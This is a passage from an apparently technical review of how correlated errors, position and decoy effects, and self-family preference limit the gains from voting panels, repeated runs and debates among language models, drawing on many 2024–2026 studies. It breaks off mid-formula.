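Researchers have mostly measured how often models make mistakes together on ordinary test questions, which have correct answers, rather than on choices that include decoys. The results show how much independence a developer gains by adding models or running one model again, but not whether a decoy would shift the models' choices in the same direction.

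### Agreement on wrong answers

Two good models agree on most questions because both are right. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) therefore counted how often two models chose the same wrong option on only the questions that both got wrong. They compared more than 350 models, mostly using answers from two public leaderboards.

| | Hugging Face leaderboard | HELM leaderboard |
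|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong option, average pair | 42% | 60% |
| Same wrong option if models chose among the wrong ones at random | 13% | 33% |

The 42% is more striking because most of the Hugging Face questions have ten options, so models that guessed would rarely choose the same one. The average pair did so more than three times as often as chance would predict. Every pair on that leaderboard agreed more often than chance, as did 97.5% of pairs on HELM. One Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong option on 99.9% of the HELM questions they both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

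However, random guessing is a weak baseline. Some wrong options are more plausible than others, and two models with nothing else in common could both choose the most plausible one. Agreement above chance therefore shows that the mistakes are not random, but it does not show that the models share a distinctive flaw.

Kim and colleagues also used a regression to find which pairs of models agree most. On HELM, it predicts 60% agreement for two models of average accuracy from different companies. The prediction rises to 74% if both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average, and falls to 52% if both are one standard deviation less accurate. Sharing a developer adds only 2 points. But on Hugging Face, sharing a developer adds 7 points, sharing a base architecture adds 8, and high accuracy in both models adds 5.

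Better models may be converging on the same mistakes. Alternatively, strong models may already get the easy questions right and miss only those with the most tempting wrong options. The measure cannot distinguish between these explanations because it treats all wrong options alike, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge.

Models also agree on judgments that have no answer key. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate CVs against job descriptions, then simulated 20 employers who each used a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if the employers had ranked applicants at random. Some of the rejected applicants were presumably unsuitable, so not all of this agreement reflects shared mistakes.

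Shared mistakes also affect models that judge other models' answers. A judge that would have given the same wrong answer marks it as correct. On the HELM benchmark, judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company as the judge.

### What a panel of nine loses

Kohli measured how much such agreement weakens a panel and found that nine models provided only about 2.2 effective votes. The models came from seven developers: GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, two Llama 4 models, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. On two datasets, MNLI and SNLI, they decided whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it, or did neither. On a third, AlphaNLI, they chose between two hypotheses. Each of these datasets supplied 1,000 items, with the majority view of 100 annotators as the correct answer. Kohli also used RewardBench,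 where a model picks the better of two responses and the correct choice is fixed in advance.

Kohli simulated how well a majority vote would do if the models voted independently. The simulation drew each model's vote independently, using estimates of how often that model gave each answer when a particular answer was correct. Kohli made these estimates separately for items on which people disagreed a little, moderately, or a lot.

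| Task | Effective votes | Panel's accuracy | Best single model | Prediction for independent votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (main dataset) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On the main dataset, all nine models were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent voters.

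Kohli tried three ways of weighting the votes to recover the lost accuracy. The first estimated each model's pattern of errors from the votes alone, and the second weighted models by their accuracy on items with known answers. Neither recovered more than 11% of the lost accuracy on any task. The third gave less weight to models whose errors resembled the others'. It recovered 21% of the lost accuracy on RewardBench but did worse than a plain majority vote on AlphaNLI.

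Using models from different companies did not provide much independence either. On the main dataset, the average correlation between models' errors was about 0.44 within a company and 0.39 between companies. The three most similar pairs each combined models from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude and Gemini. A panel of the best model from each family had only 1.93 effective votes. Dropping Gemini 2.5 Pro from the full panel raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 points, although Gemini was more accurate than four of the other eight models.

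Step-by-step reasoning did not help either, as the average correlation on the main dataset rose from 0.39 to 0.46 and the panel's accuracy fell to 69.2%. Reversing the labels in the prompt barely changed the correlation, so a shared preference for the first label cannot explain it. The models did share a context effect on RewardBench, where all nine favoured whichever response came first, even though the prompt was meant to prevent this.

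For comparison with the 2.2 effective votes out of nine, Kohli estimated that ten human annotators would provide 5.8 on the main dataset, 4.8 on SNLI and 4.0 on AlphaNLI. But Kohli simulated each group of ten by drawing labels from the overall split of opinion on an item. This treats annotators as interchangeable, so the estimates are weak evidence about any real group of people. The comparison also favours people because their own majority defines the correct answer. If most annotators share a mistake, it counts as correct, so a human panel can hardly ever be unanimously wrong.

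Some of the models' shared errors may be defensible, because people also disagreed about many of the items. Of the 51 items that all nine models missed, 36 were in the third of items on which people disagreed most, and on average 35% of annotators gave the same answer as the panel. Ambiguity doesn't fully explain the shared errors, because even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel had only 2.7 effective votes.

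Kohli's models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones might behave differently. A test on Colombian law suggests that they still share many mistakes. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. When models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. (This seems to describe all the models that failed a question together, so it may not be comparable with the 60% for pairs on HELM.)

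A majority vote of the 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions. This beat 11 of the 15 models and was about 10 points better than the average one, but Gemini 3.1 Pro alone was right on 90.5%. Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that voting does not help is therefore too strong. Voting would help a developer unless they already knew which model was best for Colombian law.

### Repeated runs of one model

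Running one model many times is cheaper than assembling a varied panel, but it usually adds even less. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, show why with questions that call for rough numerical estimates. They collected 2.5 million answers to 529 questions from 15 open models and measured each error in powers of ten, so an estimate 100 times too high has an error of 2. For run k on question j, they split the error into three parts:

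eⱼₖ = μ + cⱼ + uⱼₖ

Here μ is the model's average error over all questions, cⱼ is its average error on question j minus μ, and uⱼₖ is the part of the error that varies from run to run. Averaging more runs shrinks only the run-to-run part.

The run-to-run parts were almost perfectly independent, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.03 within a team of runs, but they were also small. In the typical model, the shared part, cⱼ, accounted for 91% of the variance in errors across questions. Averaging does not remove this shared part. For example, if a model's estimates for some quantity are 80, 100 and 125 times too high, their average is still about 100 times too high. Averaging thirty runs reduced the typical model's error by only 1.7%. If the runs had also been unbiased on each question, the reduction would have been at least 74%.

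Raising the temperature from 0.4 to 1.0 in four of the models more than quadrupled the spread of their answers to the same question, but changed the error of a team of ten by at most about 1%, because all the extra variation was of the kind that averaging removes.

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026), an audit of repeated votes, found much the same when models chose which of two responses followed an instruction better. The error correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for juries made of repeated runs of one Qwen3 model, and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. The smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time alone, 47.5% in a jury of three and 48.2% in a jury of five.

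Runs can be independent in one study and almost perfectly correlated in another because the studies compared them differently. Fortuna and Bertalanič compared runs on the same question after subtracting the model's average error on that question, while the jury audit compared them across questions. Suppose a model always gets the same half of the questions right and the other half wrong. If you know whether one run got a question right, you know whether every other run did, so the correlation across questions is perfect even though no run influences another.

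Yang, Hou and Yang predicted jury accuracy by assuming that each question has its own probability that a run gets it right, and that votes are independent once that probability is fixed. Their predictions were typically within 1 percentage point of the actual accuracy, whereas predictions that assumed full independence were typically off by 8 or 9 points. At a correlation of 0.95, the probability that a run is right is close to zero or one for most questions.

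A vote among such runs would usually leave a context shift about the same, except perhaps when products are closely matched, since runs are then more likely to disagree.

Developers can also create correlation between answers by accident. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, tested whether a model's errors on different questions tend to occur together. The errors did so when all the questions in one pass shared a random seed (the number that fixes a model's random choices) or the same worked examples in the prompt, but not when the model drew each answer independently.

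Mixing models works better than repeating one, but the benefit is limited. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that a team of five models with similar accuracy had 6.6% less error than teams that each repeated one of those models. None of the 4,928 mixtures they tested did significantly better than a team made only of the most accurate model. Part of the reason is that all 15 models overestimated quantities below a million and underestimated those above a billion, so averaging could not cancel these errors.

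### Hard questions or shared blind spots

Models could fail together because they resemble each other or because some questions are hard for anyone. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the two leaderboards and found that the answer depends heavily on how the analyst treats difficulty. They used a standard model from educational testing, in which the probability that model j gets question i right is

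Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

where θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is how easy the question is, aᵢ is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. They then measured how far the models' remaining errors were correlated after subtracting these predictions. With every question set to the same difficulty, the correlations were high. Once difficulty could vary, they shrank substantially, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

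This does not prove that the models err independently, because the estimates of difficulty come from the same models' answers. If every model has the same weakness, the analysis will classify the questions it affects as hard and find no remaining correlation. Jo and colleagues showed this by analysing only OpenAI's models, whose errors seemed hardly correlated even though the models probably share designs and training data. The correlation reappeared as they added other companies' models, which got some of the "hard" questions right.

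Jo and colleagues also prove that any pattern of joint successes and failures could come from models that are independent once the properties of each question are fixed, provided those properties can be complicated enough. Records of right and wrong answers therefore cannot establish whether models are independent in this sense without an assumption about what makes a question hard.

Kohli's measure of difficulty avoids the circularity because it is based on human disagreement. It explained only 7% of the panel's shortfall on the main dataset with three levels of difficulty, and 13.5% with ten. But sentence pairs that people disagree about may be easy for models, or vice versa, so these figures probably understate the effect of difficulty.

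The panel is wrong whether its models share a blind spot or the question is unanswerable, so the distinction doesn't matter for predicting a majority vote on a given set of questions. It does matter for improving the panel, because a different kind of model might not share the blind spot but wouldn't help with unanswerable questions.

### Faulty questions and answer keys

If an answer key is wrong, good models will all appear to make the same mistake. To check for this, Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged 29 of 529 questions on which the models agreed closely with each other but differed from the key by a factor of about 30 or more. They could independently check the answers to only four, and the models were right on all four. Most of the others were badly posed. Removing all 29 reduced the models' typical shared error by only 5%, so faulty keys were a minor cause of shared error on that test.

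They could matter more among strong models, which make fewer genuine mistakes. Manrique and colleagues examined the ten questions on Colombian law that the fewest models got right. Two depended on a document that was not in the prompt, one depended on a court ruling that was probably too recent for the models to have learned about, and one had an option that read "thirty percent (10%)". In two others, the correct option was "both" or "none", and models tended to choose something more specific. That last pattern looks more like a response to how the options are phrased than a lack of knowledge.

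A context effect can also look like a gap in knowledge. Ali searched for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together, as would happen if some models lacked a fact that those questions all required. Apart from overall skill, the largest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters. When Ali rotated the options, the pattern followed the letter rather than the question. It depended on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, so the result is a reason for caution about the method, not evidence that models in general share this preference.

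### Training data, tuning and copied output

Shared training data is the most common explanation for shared mistakes. The major developers train on much the same sources, including Wikipedia and Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. The best way to test this explanation is to train models on datasets that overlap to different degrees.

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, trained pairs of image models and pairs of small language models, varying the share of training examples that the two models in a pair had in common. They then compared the models' internal representations, the numbers that a model computes from an input on the way to its output. Representations were generally more similar when the models shared more training examples or had more similar tasks. For example, two models trained on the same pictures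 became more alike when the labels for both recorded the same features, such as shape and colour. The effect was strongest when both the data and the tasks overlapped.

This is good evidence that training on common data makes models more alike internally, but Li, Vu and colleagues did not measure whether the models made the same mistakes. Their models were also very small by today's standards. Separate data may not be enough to make models independent. They cite earlier work in which models trained on entirely different sets of the same kind of data, such as photographs of faces, still developed similar representations.

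Similar tuning is a plausible cause, but the evidence for it is less direct. Models also resemble each other in open-ended writing, where question difficulty and answer keys can't explain the similarity. Kim and colleagues cite a study by Wenger and Kenett in which models' responses to creative tasks were much more alike than people's were. They also cite Wu and colleagues, who found that the code a model writes varies less than the code it learned from, and that the output of models tuned on human feedback varies even less. That result concerns variety within one model, so it does not show that tuning makes models from different companies agree.

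Fortuna and Bertalanič found a hint of something similar. Models of the same generation had more similar errors than other pairs (a correlation of 0.87 against 0.82), while models of the same family did not. Methods that spread through the industry at a particular time, or the data available then, could produce this pattern. However, the difference was one of many the researchers examined without a prior hypothesis.

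A third possible cause is training on other models' output. Developers sometimes do this deliberately to transfer one model's abilities to another, and errors in the output could transfer too. None of these experiments varied this kind of training. Counting shared mistakes cannot identify it as the cause either, because two models trained on the same web pages could also make the same mistakes.

Of these explanations, shared training text, most of it written by people, most clearly predicts a shared decoy effect. The design Li, Vu and colleagues used could test this. An experimenter would train pairs of language models on text that overlaps to different degrees, give each model the same choices with and without a decoy, and see whether the pairs with more text in common also had more similar context shifts. The models would need to be large enough to compare products sensibly, which would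 make the experiment much more expensive than the original.

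## Experiments on panels that vote without communicating

Nobody seems to have published a decoy experiment that compares a panel of language models with its members, and the same is probably true of the compromise and similarity effects. The closest measurement is in *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels* (Hu and Qu, 2026), which used misleading advice instead of an added option. When every model saw the same wrong label, the average model's rate of false alarms about unsafe content rose from 56.5% to 87.5%, and the majority vote's rate rose to 100%.

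*Investigating the Impact of LLM Personality on Cognitive Bias Manifestation* (2025) reports that a decoy made GPT-4o more likely to choose the target but made GPT-4o mini less likely to choose it. Even two models from the same company might therefore offset each other in a vote, so tests of single models don't show how a decoy would affect a panel.

### A decoy test for panels

Starting from the decoy experiment by Itzhak and colleagues, an experimenter could test a panel with four menus for each pair of products: the pair alone, the pair with a decoy for the first product, the pair with a decoy for the second, and the pair with an option clearly worse than both. The last menu would show how much any third option affects the choice, whether or not it is a decoy.

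Many of the pairs should be close. Rajput and colleagues found that adding a label that was not a paraphrase changed Jev's top choice on 14% to 16% of contested messages, compared with 5% to 6% of all messages. The experimenter could find close pairs in a preliminary run, but she should not reuse those answers. A pair that looked close by chance will usually look less close when tested again, and she could mistake this change for a context effect. She should also include lopsided pairs, because majority voting is expected to shrink a shared shift on those pairs instead of enlarging it.

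Buchanan and Foster found the largest violations of menu independence in the models with severe position bias. Adding an option can move the existing options to new positions, so a test that uses only one order might not separate position bias from violations of menu independence. An experiment would need to show each model every order of each menu equally often.

Twelve answers per menu would cover each of the six orders of three options twice and each of the two orders of a pair six times. With nine models and 200 pairs, this comes to 86,400 answers, less than a third of the calls in the Jev study. If a model's true shift were the same for every pair, the experiment would measure it with a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points.

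The experimenter could then assemble panels from the recorded answers by drawing one answer from each model for each menu, taking the majority, and repeating this many times. Doing the same with nine answers from a single model would show whether variety among models matters. To compare the panel with its best member, she should pick the model with the smallest shift on half of the pairs and test it on the other half, because the smallest of nine measured shifts is partly due to luck.

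Most experiments on panels report accuracy, which is a poor substitute for measuring the shift. Jev's accuracy was 85.5% without an added label and between 85.3% and 86.1% with one, even though a paraphrase changed the top choice on 15% of messages.

### Bias in judgments of news headlines

Abels and Lenaerts (2025), in *Wisdom from Diversity*, measured a panel's bias as well as its accuracy. They asked 18 models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B, how likely it was that various news headlines were true. Half the headlines were genuine. In the other half, the researchers had swapped two groups, for example by changing a headline about men being more likely than women to feel better off so that women were more likely. People had rated the same headlines in an earlier study.

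Each answer became a number p, from 0 for "very unlikely" to 1 for "very likely". For two groups g and g′, the bias is

Δ = (mean p for headlines about g) − (mean p for headlines about g′)

The comparison uses only headlines of the same kind, such as genuine headlines reporting good outcomes. For ethnicity, a positive Δ means good news about White people seemed more believable than good news about African Americans.

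The two sets of headlines report different facts, so this is not quite a context shift. Information about income gaps between the groups might also give a model a reasonable basis for part of the difference.

Averaging the models' answers left their mean bias almost unchanged. On genuine headlines about ethnicity, all 18 models were biased in the same direction, by between 0.06 and 0.33. Their mean bias was 0.24, and so was the bias of panels that averaged eight models' answers, as the formula for averaging predicts. On genuine headlines about age, 10 models were biased in one direction and 7 in the other, and the panels' bias was only 0.03.

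When Abels and Lenaerts tested models on altered headlines about gender, only a minority had a statistically significant bias, but the average of their answers had a clearly significant one. The models' mean bias and the bias of the average were both 0.11 in favour of women. Averaging removed much of the variation between models, which made the shared bias easier to detect but no larger. Abels and Lenaerts describe simple averaging as potentially making biases worse, which is a stronger claim than these figures support.

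They also tried weighted averages, learning the weights from headlines whose truth was known and testing them on other headlines. One version gave each member a fixed weight. Another, called an expertise tree, could give a member different weights for headlines about age, ethnicity and gender. The table shows the results for GPT-4o, the most accurate single model, and for groups of eight.

| Who judged the headlines | Accuracy | Ethnic bias, genuine headlines | Ethnic bias, altered headlines |
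|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 72.1% | +0.24 | +0.18 |
| Models, simple average | 65.2% | +0.24 | +0.14 |
| Models, fixed weights | 70.3% | +0.14 | +0.11 |
| Models, weights by topic | 70.1% | +0.14 | +0.07 |
| People, simple average | 61.1% | +0.17 | +0.11 |
| People, weights by topic | 74.9% | +0.08 | +0.05 |
| Models and people, simple average | 64.1% | +0.21 | +0.13 |
| Models and people, weights by topic | 77.7% | +0.05 | +0.05 |

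Individual models were right 61% of the time on average. A simple average of their answers was more accurate, but three of the 18 models did better alone. Learned weights reduced the bias of model-only panels without eliminating it. Mixed panels did better still, and when they used the models that scored highest on a general knowledge test instead of randomly chosen ones, their accuracy rose to 81.3% and both biases fell to 0.04.

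Adding people did not help much without the learned weights, because people shared the models' ethnic bias. People did give the method more varied judgments to weight, since they were less likely than models to be right and wrong on the same headlines as each other. The average association was 0.39 between people and 0.86 between models, on a scale where 0 means no association and 1 is the maximum.

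A developer could adapt this method to decoys without knowing which beer is best. Using one set of products, she would choose the weights that minimise the difference between the panel's answers with and without a decoy. She would then test those weights on another set. But if every model shifts towards the target, a weighted average with positive weights will shift at least as much as the least affected model.

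The headline experiment also included a test closer to a true context effect. A headline and its swapped version make opposite claims, so someone who gives the first a probability of 0.7 should give the second about 0.3. The average of the models' answers broke this rule to some extent, although six of the models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, showed no such effect on their own. To avoid this inconsistency, a developer who knew which six these were would have done better to use one of them than to pool all 18.

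### Swapping the order for every judge

Order effects are easier to remove because a developer can reverse the order. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had judges from four families of open models choose the better of two responses to a prompt. Each judge saw each pair in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments. In 55.4% of cases, the same judge picked different winners in the two orders. (This is a rate for individual judges, not for the panel's vote.)

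| Judge | Different winner after the swap |
|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 78.8% |
| Yi 1.5 | 53.4% |
| Llama 3.1 | 47.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 42.1% |

Random variation alone cannot explain Gemma's result. If a judge picks its preferred response with probability p in either order, its two verdicts differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%. If the judge instead ignores the content and picks the first response with probability q, its verdicts differ when it picks the same position twice, which happens with probability q² + (1 − q)². Gemma's rate of 78.8% corresponds to a q of about 0.88.

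Adding judges can worsen a panel's bias toward the first response. Across the panel, judges picked it 77.8% of the time. If two responses are equally good and each judge independently picks the first with that probability, a majority vote picks it 87% of the time with three judges and 98% with eleven.

Counterbalancing, which averages a judge's scores over both orders, removes position bias even if every judge has the same bias. Let d be a judge's preference for response A over response B, and let b be the advantage it gives to whichever response comes first. The judge's score for A relative to B is d + b when A comes first and d − b when A comes second. These average to d, whatever the size or direction of b. If several judges all see the responses in a single order, averaging their scores leaves the mean of their position biases in the result, and that mean is zero only if the biases happen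 to cancel.

Developers sometimes try to save money by showing half of the judges one order and the other half the reverse. This cancels the bias only if the two halves have equally strong position biases. If Gemma sees A first and Yi sees B first, and their choices depend only on position, their average support for A is about 63% instead of 50%, because Gemma has the stronger position bias. Showing both orders to both judges would bring the average to 50%.

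The drawback appears when judges give verdicts instead of scores. If a judge picks different winners in the two orders, Awuni and colleagues count the result as a tie, which discards any preference too weak to overcome the position bias. In their study, judges' preference for responses from their own model family averaged 6.7 percentage points across all pairs, but 21.1 points across pairs where the judge picked the same winner both times. The larger figure is not a corrected estimate, because the consistent pairs include more of Qwen's judgments and fewer of Gemma's. Still, the gap shows that the treatment of ties matters a lot. The same rule would also discard weak preferences based on real differences in quality.

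A panel can lose less information than a single judge in this situation. If Gemma's two verdicts cancel out, Qwen's verdicts may still be consistent, in which case its vote decides the outcome.

No equivalent swap exists for a decoy. A developer could average the answers from two menus, each with a decoy for a different product, but the decoys' effects might differ in size. GPT-4, for instance, shifted much more towards expensive targets than towards cheap ones. Where the attributes are explicit, a developer could more simply remove any option that is worse than another in every respect before the models see the menu.

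### A bias that differs between families

Awuni and colleagues also studied family preference, a judge's tendency to favor responses from its own model family, which a mixed panel can partly cancel. They measured it by comparing the support that the same responses received from their own family's judge and from the other judges. Comparing one judge's support for its own family's responses with its support for other families' responses would make a judge from a strong family look biased merely because its family writes good responses. Qwen's responses received 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other judges, a preference of 7.6 points. The preference was 8.4 points for Gemma, 7.6 for Yi and 3.4 for Llama.

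These preferences partly cancel because each judge favours a different family. If one judge from each family votes, Gemma's preference raises average support for Gemma's responses by about 2 points, and Llama's raises support for Llama's by about 1. That leaves Gemma's responses with an advantage of only about 1 point over Llama's, much smaller than if Gemma were the only judge.

The mix of judges can change a panel's result. Panels in which one judge shared a model family with one of the two candidates reached a different outcome from a balanced panel on 18.5% of comparisons. Judges' preference for their own family may not explain all of this, since removing one family of judges from a balanced panel changed between 2.2% and 13.4% of outcomes.

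### Panels that outperform single models

Several experiments have found that panels make better judgments than single models, although the baselines differed. An early and influential example is *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga and colleagues, 2024). *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026) cites it as evidence that panels of small judges can match or beat a single larger judge at a fraction of the cost. This comparison is useful to a developer on a budget, but it does not show whether the panel was less biased than its own members, because the larger judge was not one of them.

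Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues compared panels with their average member by having three small models, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, estimate the number of disks in photographs of a jar. Before any discussion, averaging three estimates reduced the mean squared error, measured in powers of ten, from 0.230 to 0.195. A typical estimate was then wrong by a factor of about 2.8 instead of about 3. If the models' errors had been independent and unbiased, averaging would have reduced the squared error to about 0.08, so most of the error was common to the models.

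Talebirad, Parsaee and colleagues (2026), in *Wisdom of the Machines*, found a clearer benefit in another test of visual estimation. GPT-4o mini, Qwen2-VL-72B and Llama 3.2 11B Vision estimated the weights of people and objects and the prices of products from photographs. The median of the three models' estimates was more accurate than 68% of individual guesses.

Part of this advantage is built into the comparison, because the median of three guesses is never the one furthest from the truth. If all three are too low, the median is still closer to the truth than the lowest guess, even though no biases cancel. But some biases did cancel. In one example, Qwen and GPT-4o mini underestimated a person's weight and Llama overestimated it, which brought the median closer to the truth.

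Talebirad and colleagues say in their summary that the panel outperformed any single model, but in their detailed results, single models sometimes had lower error on a particular task. No model was consistently best, and the three-model median had the lowest average error across the tasks. A developer who does not know which model suits a task therefore has good reason to use the panel.

Talebirad and colleagues found no significant benefit from making each model's answers more random, but Huang and colleagues did. They had GPT-4o mini answer each of 500 multiple-choice mathematics questions 20 times, at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1. A single answer was most accurate at temperature 0, but votes among three or five answers were more accurate at the higher temperatures. The same happened when the model had to infer which of two boxes a coloured ball came from.

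These results do not necessarily conflict. Different attempts at a mathematics problem can follow different steps, so a vote can outweigh an occasional mistake. But repeated guesses about a weight may all start from the same misjudgment of the photograph, which a vote would not correct. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, all the voters were runs of one model, so the average and best members differed only by chance. The experiment did not vary the context. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) argues that voting can strengthen the effect of slanted wording, as the theory for repeated runs predicts.

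Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, made the harder comparison, between the panel and its best member. Fifteen models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, estimated the probability of events from an online prediction market. Douven used 160 questions to train two methods of combining the estimates, a logistic regression and a small neural network, and tested them on 94 questions resolved after every model's training data ended. Both methods had a lower mean squared error than every individual model and did better than simple methods such as the mean and median.

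The regression performed about as well as the neural network, and Douven attributes the gain to a good weighting of models that make different errors. But a regression can also adjust for probabilities that tend to be too high or too low across all the models, which a plain average cannot do. Some of the gain could therefore come from a correction that would have improved a single model too.

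## Experiments on agents that discuss before deciding

Models in a silent panel never see each other's answers, but models in a discussion do. A model that resisted a decoy could then persuade the others to resist it too, or they could persuade it to make their mistake. The best evidence on context effects in such discussions concerns the order, length and popularity of the options, not decoys.

### How a debate round works

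*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) tested a common form of debate with three models. Each model first answers the question separately. It then receives the question again, with its own answer and the other two models' answers and reasons, and gives an updated answer. After two rounds of updating, the majority answer becomes the group's answer.

Some debates give the models different roles. In *Judging with Many Minds*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had one model score two responses to a prompt and explain its scores. A second model, the critic, objected and gave its own scores. The first model then kept or revised its verdict, and the exchange continued for three rounds.

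Ma and colleagues compared debate with a meta-judge, an additional model that reads the separate verdicts of two to four judges and then selects one or writes its own. Information passes only from the judges to the meta-judge, so the judges cannot influence each other. In a debate, a second model can adopt the first model's mistake, and the first then receives that agreement as apparent support.

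### Four biases before and after a debate

Ma and colleagues used 919 pairs of responses and four models: GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-V3 and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. They changed one thing in the prompt at a time and counted how often this left the verdict unchanged. Without a debate, the verdict stayed the same 69% to 88% of the time, depending on the model and the change.

| Change to the prompt | Effect of the first debate round on consistency | Effect of a meta-judge on consistency |
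|---|---|---|
| Swapping the two responses (position) | −9.4 points | +0.1 |
| Lengthening one response (verbosity) | −8.4 | −1.1 |
| Saying that most people prefer one response (bandwagon) | −4.4 | −2.6 |
| Asking the judge to reason first (chain-of-thought) | −11.1 | −2.0 |

Later rounds did not reverse the losses, apart from a recovery of about half a point for the bandwagon change. Larger models were also affected. When DeepSeek-V3 debated another copy of itself, its consistency after a swap fell from 82.1% to 71.5% on one of the two datasets. The size of the drop also varied with the critic. On the same dataset, the Qwen judge's consistency fell from 77.2% to 75.4% with Llama as critic, but to 59.4% with DeepSeek-V3.

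These figures probably overstate how much debate enlarges context shifts. Ma and colleagues encouraged the critic to disagree, which could unsettle a verdict regardless of the prompt. Their measure also counts every changed verdict, including random changes. If a judge prefers response A in 90% of runs, whichever response comes first, two of its verdicts will differ 18% of the time by chance. If a critic's objections weaken that preference to 80%, they will differ 32% of the time, although the order still has no effect. Running the same debate twice on an unchanged prompt would show how much of the inconsistency is noise. The chain-of-thought result is also weak evidence of bias, because a judge that reasons first may have good grounds for changing its verdict.

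The meta-judge results are easier to interpret because nobody told the judges to disagree. Pools of two judges lowered consistency by about 2 points, while pools of three or four made no significant difference overall. With four judges and a meta-judge that wrote its own verdict, consistency after a swap rose by 2.7 points, possibly because the judges' position biases partly cancelled. The bias caused by a statement about what most people prefer is less likely to cancel in this way.

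Ma and colleagues also tried a critic with no position bias. They used PINE, a method that changes how a model processes its input so that the order of the responses cannot affect its verdict. The table shows how often the verdict stayed the same when the responses were swapped.

| Judge and dataset | No debate | Three rounds with a copy of itself | Three rounds with the PINE critic |
|---|---|---|---|
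| GPT-4o mini, MT-Bench | 79.3% | 64.8% | 83.1% |
| GPT-4o mini, CALM | 79.3% | 69.2% | 81.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MT-Bench | 81.4% | 72.7% | 82.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, CALM | 82.3% | 69.0% | 78.8% |

The PINE critic did much better than an ordinary one, but the debate beat the judge alone by more than a point only for GPT-4o mini. PINE ran on an older Qwen model, which could explain part of its advantage over other critics. A fairer comparison would use the same Qwen model as the critic with PINE switched off.

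Adding PINE to the meta-judge's pool made little difference. The meta-judge selected PINE's verdicts less often than chance, perhaps because the older model wrote less convincing explanations. Finished verdicts don't easily show which judge would have decided differently if the responses had been in the other order.

### A game with no right answer

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that interact without a question to answer. In each round of a game, two agents drawn at random from a group each name one of two words, such as "his" or "her". If the words match, both agents gain 100 points, and if not, both lose 50. Each agent remembers only its last five encounters. The game continues with new pairs until nearly all recent encounters end in a match or the time limit is reached.

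Each group consisted of copies of one model, either GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 or QwQ-32B (a Qwen model). Calling a model for every move would have been too expensive for large groups, so Flint and colleagues recorded each model's probability of choosing each word for all 1,365 possible memories and simulated the game from those probabilities. The simulations closely matched games played by the models themselves.

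In groups of 24, interaction changed individual preferences in three ways, all of which appeared with both Llama and GPT-4o:

- It enlarged a preference. Agents that initially leaned towards "Mexican" over "American" formed groups that settled on "Mexican" more often than the agents' first choices would suggest.
- It created one. Agents that were neutral between "White" and "African" formed groups that favoured "African".
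- It overturned one. Agents that initially leaned towards "straight" over "gay" formed groups that favoured "gay".

A majority vote among independent copies of a model can do only the first of these, by exaggerating the copies' existing preference. Interaction can do the others because an agent's first choice does not determine how it responds to experience. For example, a model might choose two words equally often at first, but repeat "African" after 95% of successful matches and "White" after only 85%. Agreement on "White" would then break down more often. Qwen and Phi groups settled on "her" while GPT-4o and Llama groups settled on "his", although all four models had nearly identical initial preferences for that pair.

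Larger groups were more predictable. With GPT-4o and the words "White" and "African", these were the chances that a group would settle on "African":

| Agents in the group | 3 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game | 59.9% | 72.0% | 98.1% | 100% |
| One majority vote by neutral voters, ties broken at random | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Group size could also change the direction of the bias. Llama groups reversed the preference for "straight" only when they had at least six members, so a test on a group of three would not have shown the reversal.

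Flint and colleagues explain the certainty in large groups with a mean-field model, which replaces individual agents with the share of the group in each memory state. If xₖ is the share in state k, it changes according to

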